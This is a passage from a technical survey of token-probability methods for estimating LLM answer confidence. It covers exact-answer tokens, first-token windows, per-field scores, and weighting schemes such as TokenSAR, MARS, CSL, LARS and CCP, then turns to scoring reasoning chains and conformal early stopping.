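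String matching still requires identifying the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a second language model to extract it. They define exact answer tokens as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". Testing every possible modification would be impractical, so they used the definition only to check extractions by hand.

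For tasks with a fixed set of answers, simple rules found the exact answer words. For open questions, a program searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, Mistral 7B Instruct was given the question and response and asked to copy out the short answer. The program checked that this text occurred in the response and allowed up to five attempts. Questions without a valid extraction were excluded from the experiment.

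This procedure usually takes the span of a right answer from the reference and the span of a wrong one from a model. If the model's spans tend to be longer, wrong answers have more tokens and so more chances of a low probability, which would inflate the AUROC of the minimum token probability. Orgad and colleagues chose the method to save computation. A deployed system has no reference answer, so it would have to extract every span with a model. That seems feasible, since in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, four models extracted the answers from their own responses with success rates of 95% to 99%.

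### What exact answer tokens add to token probabilities

Orgad and colleagues tested both token probabilities and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The paper is best known for its probe results, but the token probabilities are more relevant to G-NLL. One of the scores tested is the smallest token probability in the response, which ranks answers exactly as the maximum token NLL does. The table shows this score's AUROC for the two versions of Mistral 7B, each answering freely with greedy decoding.

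| Dataset | Instruct, all tokens | Instruct, exact answer | Base, all tokens | Base, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Math problems | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Winobias | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Winogrande | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

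Restricting the score to the exact answer helped the instruction-tuned model far more than the base model. The most likely reason is that the instruction-tuned model put more text around its answers, so there was more to exclude. The two models also received different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

Restricting the score to the exact answer didn't help on every task. On Winogrande, which asks which of two people or things a word in a sentence refers to, it lowered the instruction-tuned model's AUROC from 0.59 to below chance, so the surrounding words must have carried some information about errors that the answer did not. On a task with three labels, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, the average probability of the base model's exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, which means it ranked almost every pair of a right and a wrong answer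 backwards. The probability may have reflected which label the model had written instead of how sure the model was.

The probes also did best at the exact answer. For the instruction-tuned model on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last exact answer token and 0.71 at the last token of the response. Probes beat the smallest token probability in the exact answer on Winobias, 0.92 to 0.57, but the two were nearly equal for the base model on TriviaQA. Probes need labelled answers, and one trained on a different dataset rarely did better than a simple score from the exact answer's tokens. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, which kept its lead on new datasets, fits this exception because those datasets all involve answering questions about a passage.

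The models in this experiment are from 2023 and 2024. Alves and Vermeersch later tested the same idea on token probabilities, and their comparison avoids the extraction problem because the schema marks the answer whether it is right or wrong. Other later work has moved away from a fixed definition of the answer. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains an error detector on internal activations while learning which tokens to use, so it doesn't show which token probabilities to count.

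### Scoring only the first tokens

A simpler rule is to count only the first $t$ tokens, regardless of meaning. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, tried it on one-line summaries that GPT-3.5-turbo, CodeLlama 70B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote for 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. They counted a summary as correct if its similarity to the programmer's own summary passed a threshold, which they chose to match human ratings. With the basic prompt, between 13% and 26% of the summaries were correct by this standard.

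With every token counted, the geometric mean of the token probabilities was far too confident. Its ECE ranged from 0.31 to 0.68. Platt scaling reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.03. Virk and colleagues also report a skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of a forecaster who always reports the overall success rate $\bar y$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1 - \bar y)}.$$

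A skill of 0 means the confidence values are no more useful than the constant forecast. Before rescaling, every model had negative skill, down to −3.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo on Python. After rescaling, skill ranged from 0.03 to 0.11.

The researchers found that token probabilities rise along a summary, since the opening words narrow down what can follow. In CodeLlama's Java summaries, the median probability was above 0.9 after 20 tokens, so these later tokens dilute the mean. For GPT-3.5-turbo on Java, including each of the first seven tokens increased the skill, and including more reduced it. The researchers had already applied Platt scaling to these figures, so overconfidence that rescaling would remove can't be the only cause of the decline.

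To choose $t$ fairly, Virk and colleagues divided the functions into five groups. They found the value with the highest skill on four groups, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The Brier score improved significantly in seven of the twelve combinations of model, language and prompting method, five of them on Java. Python summaries were shorter, so the rule had fewer late tokens to remove. Virk and colleagues recommend choosing $t$ separately for each setting. They don't report ECE for the shortened scores.

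The rule suits this task because a summary usually states its subject early. It would work badly for a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is", where the first five tokens contain none of the answer. A summary here also has to resemble a programmer's to count as correct, so some uncertainty about wording is uncertainty about correctness. Strictly separating content from wording would discard useful information. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses similar windows on debates between models, measuring them either as a number of tokens or as a share of the response.

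### A separate confidence for each field

A structured response can contain many answers, some more certain than others. In *Native Association*, Dmitriev and Liba (2026) trained a 0.77-billion-parameter vision-language model to describe sports broadcasts. For each player in the picture, the model writes a block with the player's position, team and shirt number. A single score for the whole output would combine all the players, so the researchers score each field by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

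For shirt numbers, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.879. Accepting every number gave a precision of 0.71, and accepting only the half with the highest confidence raised it to 0.96. The confidence values were too high, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.15.

The geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the minimum performed about equally well on these fields, which makes sense because a shirt number has only one or two tokens, and with one token all three are identical. They can still rank answers of different lengths differently. If "23" has tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.70, its geometric mean of 0.79 ranks it as more certain than a "7" with probability 0.75, while its minimum of 0.70 ranks it as less certain. Such cases were evidently too rare or too close to matter. The comparison didn't include the sum, so it doesn't show that G-NLL would do equally well.

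Choosing the right field isn't always enough. The same calculation on the four tokens that give a player's position as a box had an AUROC of 0.507, which is no better than guessing. Each token is one of 1,000 coordinates, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. Neighbouring coordinates are therefore nearly interchangeable, like paraphrases, so a low probability for one of them doesn't necessarily mean the box is wrong.

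### Rescoring the finished text

Both systems with fixed fields use constrained decoding, which changes the recorded probabilities. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$, and $\tilde p$ the rescaled probability. Then $\tilde p(y_t) = p(y_t)/Z_t$, and so

$$-\log p(y_t) = -\log \tilde p(y_t) - \log Z_t.$$

Scores that a system records during constrained decoding omit the last term. In the earlier example, where rescaling raised the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.75, the recorded score would omit 0.916 of the full negative log-likelihood of 1.204.

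To recover each token's probability without the format restriction, the system feeds the prompt and the finished response back into the model in a second pass. Because the response is already written, the model can process all positions at once instead of one after another. In Dmitriev and Liba's system, this took about 150 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the time needed to generate the output.

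The second pass corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the text, which may differ from what the model would have written freely. In an extreme case from Dmitriev and Liba, the model without the format restriction repeated a start token until it reached the length limit and never described a player. The rescored output is then a poor substitute for the model's greedy answer, and the theoretical argument for G-NLL doesn't cover it. A sum over the whole text may also include large values from forced format tokens. A bracket to which the model gave probability 0.001 adds 6.9, far more than most answers do. If every response contains the same bracket with the same probability, the ranking stays the same, but the confidence drops by a factor of a thousand. Scoring only the answer field leaves these values out, though the field's probabilities still depend on the forced text before it.

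### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can compute all of these scores. For closed models, this depends on the provider. Toney-Wails and Wails wrote in *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) that, in late 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. Dmitriev and Liba wrote in 2026 that closed vision-language services did not provide a confidence score for individual fields by default.

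G-NLL needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, so twenty candidates per step are enough for it, but they give only an approximate entropy. A second pass scores existing text, so it is impossible through an interface that returns probabilities only for newly generated tokens. Users who request a fixed output format also need to know whether the provider calculates probabilities before or after blocking the tokens that the format forbids.

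Even with access to token probabilities, the choice of tokens is easy to overlook. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) present an auditing tool that shows people without technical training the probability of every token. To summarize a whole response, they suggest the mean log-probability over all tokens, which did much worse than the answer field in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment. An auditor would do better to look at the probabilities of the answer tokens.

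## Weighting tokens by meaning in free text

To score the answer alone, a program must find it, but an answer in ordinary prose may have no clear boundary. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", the first word is the answer, while in "He resigned because the board had lost confidence in him", most of the words help explain why he resigned. Several methods therefore weight each token, so that a token can count partially. These methods usually rank answers better than the mean negative log-likelihood does. Their advantage over the plain sum is less clear because some of the papers that proposed them compared them only with the mean.

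### One formula for sums, means and subsets

A weighted score multiplies the negative log-likelihood of each token by a weight $w_t$ and adds up the results:

$$U_w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\bigl[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr].$$

The simpler scores are special cases.

| Score | Weights |
|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 for every token |
| Mean NLL | 1/T for every token |
| Sum over content tokens | 1 for content tokens, 0 for the rest |
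| Mean over n content tokens | 1/n for content tokens, 0 for the rest |
| Maximum token NLL | 1 for the least probable token, 0 for the rest |

The selection rule for function calls corresponds to the third row. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) expresses two methods for free text, TokenSAR and MARS, in this general form. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also groups them this way.

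In TokenSAR, MARS and contextualized sequence likelihood, the weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the token values. It lies between the lowest and highest of those values and doesn't automatically grow with length. Comparing the score with the unweighted mean therefore isolates the effect of the weights, whereas comparing it with G-NLL also reflects a difference in normalization. In a one-token answer, the token always has weight 1, so these methods can't change the score.

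### Deleting words and measuring the change in meaning

TokenSAR weights each token by how much meaning the answer loses without it. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model that is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". The answer's meaning depends on "density", but the model may be much less certain about "of", because it could have stopped after the first word.

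To see how common this is, they examined answers from the 13-billion-parameter model OPT to conversational questions about short passages. Most tokens had little effect on the meaning, and together these tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty. They added up the uncertainty of all tokens with similar relevance, so the result partly reflects the number of irrelevant tokens and doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token is more uncertain than a relevant one.

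TokenSAR has three steps:

1. Delete one token from the answer. A separate model rates how similar the question with the shortened answer is to the question with the full answer, from 0 to 1. The relevance of the token is 1 minus this similarity.
2. Repeat this for every token, and divide each relevance by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each token's negative log-likelihood by its weight and add up the results.

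The table works through the density answer with invented probabilities and similarities.

| Token | Probability | Negative log | Similarity without it | Relevance | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.074 |
| of | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| an | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| object | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
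| Total | | 1.296 | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.141 |

The word "of" contributes 71% of the plain sum but only a third of the weighted score.

*MARS* (short for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) also removes words, but it measures whether the remaining text still answers the question. It uses a model that other researchers had trained to judge answers against a reference. The full answer serves as the reference, and the model estimates the probability $o$ that the answer is still correct after one phrase has gone. The importance of the phrase is $1 - o$. A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, and the tokens in a phrase split its share equally. If $u_t$ is the share of token $t$, its weight is

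$$w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2}.$$

Half of the total weight is therefore spread evenly, as in the mean, and the other half depends on importance. The softmax temperature is 0.01, so a phrase whose importance is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 ($e^5$) times as much of the second half. Unless the top phrases are nearly tied, one phrase gets almost all of that half.

If "density" in the example takes all of the 0.5 assigned by meaning, its weight is $0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625$, the other three tokens have 0.125 each, and the score is 0.215. This score can be compared with that of a wrong one-word answer to another question, to which the model gave probability 0.75.

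| Score | "density of an object" (right) | One-word answer (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.296 | 0.288 |
| Mean | 0.324 | 0.288 |
| TokenSAR | 0.141 | 0.288 |
| MARS | 0.215 | 0.288 |

The sum and the mean both rank the wrong answer as more certain. TokenSAR and MARS reverse the order because they give less weight to the uncertainty about "of".

Deleting single tokens works badly when a tokenizer splits words into pieces. Removing "Shake" from "Shakespeare" leaves a fragment that was rare in the similarity model's training data, a problem that Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) raise in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*. Working with phrases avoids most of this problem. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.702 for the mean, 0.725 for MARS with single tokens and 0.751 for MARS with phrases, so about half of the gain came from keeping related tokens together.

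How a phrase's weight is divided among its tokens also matters. Giving it all to the least certain token worked as well as an equal split, with an AUROC of 0.751. Giving it all to the most certain token, which is often the last piece of a name, lowered AUROC to 0.699, slightly below the unweighted mean.

### Reading the weights from the model's attention

Which words matter in an answer depends on the question. Asked what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, a model may begin by repeating the date, which has little bearing on whether the answer is right. The date would matter most if the question were when he landed on the Moon. Lin and colleagues use the model's own attention to find the relevant words. Attention is how a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. At each position, many parallel units called heads each give every earlier token a weight. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads.

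Contextualized sequence likelihood (CSL) works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks it to decide whether the answer is correct.
3. The method ignores the decision. It records how much attention each head pays to each answer token from the last position of the prompt.
4. It averages this attention over ten selected heads and rescales the result so that the weights add up to 1.

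To select the heads, the researchers compute a separate weighted score from every head on 1,000 questions with graded answers, measure each score's AUROC and keep the ten best heads. Averaging over all heads works less well because many of them track grammar or other features that have little to do with correctness. The ranking of heads was very stable between different questions from the same dataset. On Natural Questions with Mistral, the rank correlation between two sets of questions was above 0.97.

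Lin and colleagues also checked whether attention changed with the question. They asked "when", "who" and "what" questions about the same sentence on the Moon landing, and attention to the relevant words increased each time. But in individual answers, the selected heads sometimes emphasized words that a person would not consider important. Attention is also used to select tokens in chains of reasoning.

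### Removing doubt about the wording

Weights can reduce the influence of an uncertain word, but they don't distinguish doubt about a fact from doubt about which synonym to use at the same position. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* proposes claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which changes the probability itself. CCP is meant to keep the uncertainty about what a claim says and remove the uncertainty about its wording and about which claim comes next.

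For each word, CCP takes the model's ten most likely alternatives and puts each one in place of the original. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then sorts the results into three groups:

- If the new text entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning.
- If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a competing version of the same claim.
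- If it does neither, the alternative starts a different claim, and CCP ignores it.

With $E$ for the alternatives that entail the original, including the original word itself, and $K$ for those that contradict it,

$$\text{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{v \in E} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in E \cup K} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a model has written "She studied" and gives probability 0.40 to "film", 0.20 to "cinema", 0.10 each to "law" and "physics", and 0.20 to "in". The greedy choice is "film". "Cinema" means the same, and "law" and "physics" contradict it. "In" would begin a different claim, about where she studied, so CCP leaves it out. CCP is $(0.40 + 0.20)/(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.75$, compared with 0.40 for "film" alone. CCP is never lower than the chosen word's own probability, because the numerator includes that probability and the denominator is at most 1.

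CCP gives function words such as "the" and "of" a value of 1, which removes them from the score. It then multiplies the values of the remaining words in a claim without dividing by length. It is therefore closer to a sum over content tokens than to a mean, but it uses corrected probabilities instead of the original ones.

### Learning the score from graded answers

Some information about errors can't be captured by any set of weights. In the answer "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", the word "might" expresses doubt, but a weighted score uses only the word's probability, which may be high. Yaldiz and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B was about equally accurate on dates and names of people in TriviaQA, but gave the dates higher probabilities. If an answer consists entirely of a date, moving weight between its tokens may not correct that bias.

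They therefore trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to produce the score. Their method, learnable response scoring (LARS), gives RoBERTa the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by a code for its probability. The researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and use a different vector as the code for each. RoBERTa learns from answers that GPT-3.5-turbo had graded as right or wrong. LARS computes the score as a general function of the words and probabilities, so it has no token weights that a user could inspect.

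The labels also let LARS learn which kinds of answers tend to be wrong, regardless of how certain the model was. In a test with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a version given only the text had an AUROC of 0.750, about the same as MARS (0.751) and TokenSAR (0.747). A version given only the probabilities reached 0.721, and the full method reached 0.851. The text and the probabilities complement each other, but LARS's lead over the other scores doesn't come only from a better way of combining token probabilities.

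### Gains over the mean

*MARS* reports results for five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. Its baseline for a single answer was the mean negative log-likelihood of the tokens. The weights raised AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The gain averaged 0.028 overall, with averages of 0.049 on TriviaQA, 0.024 on Natural Questions and 0.013 on WebQA. The gain for semantic entropy was much smaller, at most 0.015, perhaps because grouping several answers by meaning already removes part of the uncertainty about wording.

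The tests of LARS included MARS and TokenSAR on the same answers. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Question set | Mean | MARS | TokenSAR | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.846 |
| Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.788 |
| WebQA | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.703 |
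| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.742 |

LARS was trained on questions from the same dataset in every row except WebQA, where it was trained only on the two question sets above it. MARS gained less than in its original tests. It fell below the mean on arithmetic, and for Llama 2 13B it was below the mean on all four datasets. The two papers share most of their authors, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference. The set of models had changed, and the benefit of MARS evidently depends on the model.

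### Whether weighting beats the plain sum

Aichberger and colleagues object that the MARS and LARS papers use only length-normalized scores as single-answer baselines, and that Duan and colleagues leave out single-answer scores altogether. This matters because the mean can be a weak baseline. When Aichberger and colleagues tested full sentences, the sum's AUROC was 0.07 higher than the mean's, more than twice the average gain from MARS. Dropping the division by length might therefore help as much as adding a second model to weight the tokens, but they didn't test the weighting methods, so the question remains open.

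The objection applies only in part to TokenSAR. Duan and colleagues tested both the sum and the mean, but averaged each over several sampled answers instead of using the greedy answer. On TriviaQA and SciQ with four instruction-tuned models, the sum had an AUROC of 0.675, the mean 0.644 and TokenSAR 0.678. On conversational and trivia questions with pretrained models, the sum had 0.643, the mean 0.712 and TokenSAR 0.715. TokenSAR beat the better of the two simple scores by only 0.003 each time, but it is useful if one doesn't know in advance whether to divide by length.

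The strongest results in Duan and colleagues' paper come from SAR, which combines TokenSAR with a comparison between sampled answers. On the instruction-tuned models, that comparison alone had an AUROC of 0.727, and adding token weights lowered it to 0.724. On the pretrained models, the weights raised it from 0.696 to 0.742. However, adding the weights also introduced length normalization, which by itself raised the plain score's AUROC by 0.069 on those models.

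Lin and colleagues made the direct comparison that Aichberger and colleagues ask for. They computed the sum, the mean, TokenSAR and CSL on the same greedy answers from Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both accepted it, which matched human judgments on 92% to 98% of answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Question set | Sum (G-NLL) | Mean | TokenSAR | CSL |
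|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| CoQA (conversational) | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.761 |

CSL beat G-NLL for every model on every question set, by 0.038 on average, which is the clearest evidence that weighting tokens can improve on G-NLL's unweighted sum. The gain was smallest on TriviaQA, where G-NLL was already strong. However, CSL used 1,000 graded answers to choose its heads, which the other three scores did not use. TokenSAR did worse than G-NLL on TriviaQA with all three models. Lin and colleagues describe a version of TokenSAR that compares the full and shortened answers without the question, so their results may understate the original's performance.

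Ou and colleagues ran a small test comparing MARS with the sequence probability, not divided by length. With Llama 3.2 1B, MARS had an AUROC of 0.626 and the sequence probability had 0.618, each with a reported uncertainty of 0.007, so this is weak evidence that MARS is better. LARS beat the mean by 0.156 on TriviaQA, much more than the sum did in any of these comparisons, so LARS would probably beat the sum there too. This is less certain on WebQA, where LARS beat the mean by 0.071.

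CCP was tested on individual claims and compared with the sum and perplexity over each claim's own words. Four models wrote English biographies of 100 well-known people, and GPT-4 split the texts into claims. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

| Model | Sum | Perplexity | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
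| Jais 13B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

CCP also beat the sum on hand-checked biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Its lead in AUROC ranged from 0.12 for the Chinese model Yi to 0.01 for GPT-4 in Arabic, where only 7.5% of the claims were unsupported. On 100 hand-checked English claims, the AUROC was 0.78 for CCP, 0.67 for the sum and 0.72 for the automatic fact-checker.

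In a further test with Vicuna, ignoring function words raised CCP's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66 but lowered the plain sum's from 0.60 to 0.59. Ignoring these words therefore helped only when the method also regrouped the alternatives by meaning.

### Independent tests of TokenSAR and CCP

Later tests are unfavourable to TokenSAR. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores, including TokenSAR, G-NLL and perplexity, and judged weighting tokens by semantic importance counterproductive in most settings. On question answering with several judges, TokenSAR reached the top three in 6.2% of the tests, compared with 37.5% for G-NLL. It was also the only score whose rate didn't improve when the researchers chose the most favourable grading rule. Adding token weights to the part of SAR that compares sampled answers lowered its top-three rate from 43.8% to 12.5%. The researchers' stake in G-NLL doesn't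 explain this last result, because the unweighted comparison of sampled answers did better than G-NLL.

*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. TokenSAR had a lower AUROC than perplexity in 17 of 18 test settings and tied in the other, averaging 0.740 against perplexity's 0.761. CCP beat perplexity in all 18, with an average of about 0.79, so its advantage isn't limited to the biographies its inventors tested it on. These figures don't show how far CCP is ahead of the summed negative log-likelihood on the same answers, because they only compare the methods with perplexity.

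It is unclear why TokenSAR beats the mean in some papers and loses to it in others. Its original tests graded answers by word overlap, but tests by Lin et al. and Yaldiz et al. used language models as judges and still found small gains. The similarity model may also suit some styles of answer better than others. How much deleting a token changes an answer's meaning does not reliably show which token probabilities predict errors.

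### Calibration

Like the mean, weights that add up to 1 usually give confidence values far above the probability of the string. In the density example, the string has probability 0.27, while the confidence is 0.72 with the mean, 0.81 with MARS and 0.87 with TokenSAR.

In Ou and colleagues' test of Llama 3.2 1B, MARS ranked the answers slightly better than the sequence probability but had a higher ECE, at 0.448 against 0.290. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.402 against 0.290. A fitted rescaling could correct much of this miscalibration without changing the ranking. LARS may need less correction because it trains with the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities, but its published comparisons measure only ranking. The CCP paper does not study calibration either, and suggests rescaling the scores afterwards.

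### Extra models, labels and transfer

Each of these methods needs more than the greedy answer and its token probabilities.

| Method | Additional computation | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | One similarity comparison per token | None |
| MARS | One pass through a model with 110 million parameters | None |
| CSL | A second pass through the language model, with access to its attention | 1,000 in the experiments |
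| LARS | One pass through a model with 125 million parameters | Answers to 1,000 questions gave good results |
| CCP | Up to ten comparisons per word, and a way to split text into claims | None |

Most of these methods add little computation. MARS originally needed a separate pass for every phrase, so its developers built a single small model that finds the phrases and scores them together. This adds about 1.5% to the computation of a model with seven billion parameters. CCP increased the time for 100 biographies from 18.5 to 20.1 seconds, or to 19.1 seconds with a smaller inference model that worked equally well. These times exclude splitting the text into claims, which the researchers did with GPT-4.

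Access to the model can be a harder limit. TokenSAR, MARS and LARS work with any provider that returns the probabilities of the chosen tokens. CCP also needs the alternative tokens at each step, and using five instead of ten lowered its AUROC by 0.02. CSL needs the model's attention weights, so it is practical only with open models.

Methods that learn from graded answers lose much of their advantage on new tasks. Lin and colleagues selected attention heads on conversational questions and applied them to the other two question sets. CSL's gain over the mean fell from 0.019 to 0.009 on TriviaQA and from 0.040 to 0.015 on Natural Questions. With the transferred heads, its lead over G-NLL on TriviaQA was only 0.005. A variant that uses attention from ordinary generation, without the extra prompt, did about as well as CSL on the original questions but sometimes fell below the mean after transfer.

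LARS transferred well from two sets of factual questions to a third, but poorly to arithmetic. Trained on trivia and search questions, it had an average AUROC of 0.626 on GSM8K, the same as TokenSAR, compared with 0.742 when trained on arithmetic. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to assess names of people and organizations, which helps little with numerical answers. LARS transferred better between language models. Trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, it reached 0.836 on answers from Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.874 when trained on Llama 3's answers.

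Methods without labels can also fail to transfer, because their helper models have learned from particular kinds of text. MARS raised AUROC by only 0.005 on 415 medical questions, where answers often ran to several sentences. When Yaldiz and colleagues translated TriviaQA and used MARS inside an entropy score, its gain over the unweighted version fell from 0.054 in English to 0.003 in Turkish. CCP's performance depends on how much text its inference model is given. On Vicuna's biographies, its AUROC was 0.66 when the inference model was given the part of the claim before the word in question. When the model was given everything in the sentence up to that word, it treated too many alternatives as equivalent, and AUROC dropped to 0.59, slightly below the plain sum.

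## Choosing tokens in chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of reasoning tokens before an answer of two or three. For such a response, summing the negative log-likelihood over all tokens, averaging it over all tokens, and scoring only the answer tokens all give confidence values that are hard to use.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.05, then a three-token answer with probability 0.999 for each token. G-NLL is about 100, so the confidence $\exp(-100)$ is practically zero. The mean over all tokens gives a confidence of 0.95, and the answer tokens alone give 0.997. If the model had made a doubtful choice at one reasoning step, picking a token with probability 0.30, G-NLL would rise by only about 1.2, the mean would barely move, and the answer tokens' probabilities might not change.

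### The doubt is in the reasoning

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, define the confidence they want as the probability of the answer $a$ to a question $x$ over every possible chain of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x).$$

Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of reading a word problem in a way that leads to 42, and a 0.4 probability of reading it in a way that leads to 36. After the reasoning, it writes the matching answer with probability 0.99. The overall probability of 42 is then about 0.6, but the answer tokens get 0.99 because they are conditioned on reasoning that already leads to 42. In the earlier example, the word "an" raised the probability of "okapi" in the same way.

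Nobody can add up all possible chains, so self-consistency estimates the total by sampling several complete responses and counting how often each answer appears. This multiplies the computation needed. The table shows how scores from a single response performed in tests by Li, Qiang and colleagues. It averages results from nine models with one to nine billion parameters on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, and BBH, a mixed set of logic, mathematics and common-sense tasks.

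| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, answer tokens | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 | 0.661 | 0.381 |
| Mean probability, all tokens | 0.611 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.415 | 0.593 | 0.426 |
| Product, all tokens | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.453 |

The researchers discarded responses at random until each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A score that is near 0 for all responses, or near 1 for all of them, therefore has an ECE of about 0.5.

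By that measure the full product is useless as a probability, yet it ranked the answers best on GSM8K and MATH. It did about as well as self-consistency with five samples, which had AUROCs of 0.664 and 0.795. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the full product's ranking performance to length, since wrong responses were longer on these two datasets. On BBH, worked examples in the prompt kept the lengths similar, and the full product ranked answers less well than the answer tokens did.

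The answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.739 on MATH even though their probabilities were mostly close to 1. The difference between 0.9999 and 0.98 hardly matters for calibration, but it can rank a correct answer above an incorrect one.

### Asking for the answer early

A model often reaches its final answer long before it stops reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) aligned 3,200 chains of reasoning from mathematics, science and programming at the point where the final answer first appeared. On average, the model's token confidence changed sharply at that point, but the change was not visible in individual chains, so it can't simply be used to mark where to score. String matching was also unreliable for finding where the answer first appeared, so the researchers used a reasoning model instead.

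In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) avoid the search by making the model answer before it has finished reasoning. After each paragraph of reasoning, the program adds the words "Final Answer" and the opening of an answer box. The model completes the box with greedy decoding, and the score is the mean log-likelihood of the tokens inside. If the score is high enough, the model stops there. Otherwise, the program discards the answer and the reasoning continues. Early in a chain, the reasoning may not have settled the answer, so the likelihood of the answer tokens can still reflect real doubt.

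The score is not a probability of being right, and the thresholds that gave the same error rate differed greatly between the signals that Wang and colleagues compared. They therefore choose the threshold from labelled examples. The user sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the share of questions where the system stops with a wrong answer. For each threshold, the program measures this share on $n$ validation questions and accepts the threshold only if

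$$\text{observed share} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 questions and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is 0.15, so a limit of 20% requires an observed share of at most 5%. Strictly, the guarantee covers one threshold fixed in advance, while the program tries many.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on 1,011 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, which they split at random 40 times, with about 50 problems for validation each time. With Qwen3 8B, the corrected thresholds kept errors on the remaining problems below the limit, while uncorrected thresholds often exceeded it. The correction is therefore a good way to make stopping decisions with an uncalibrated score. When they added a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, their selection procedure consistently selected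 it over the likelihood of the trial answer.

### The gap between the top two tokens

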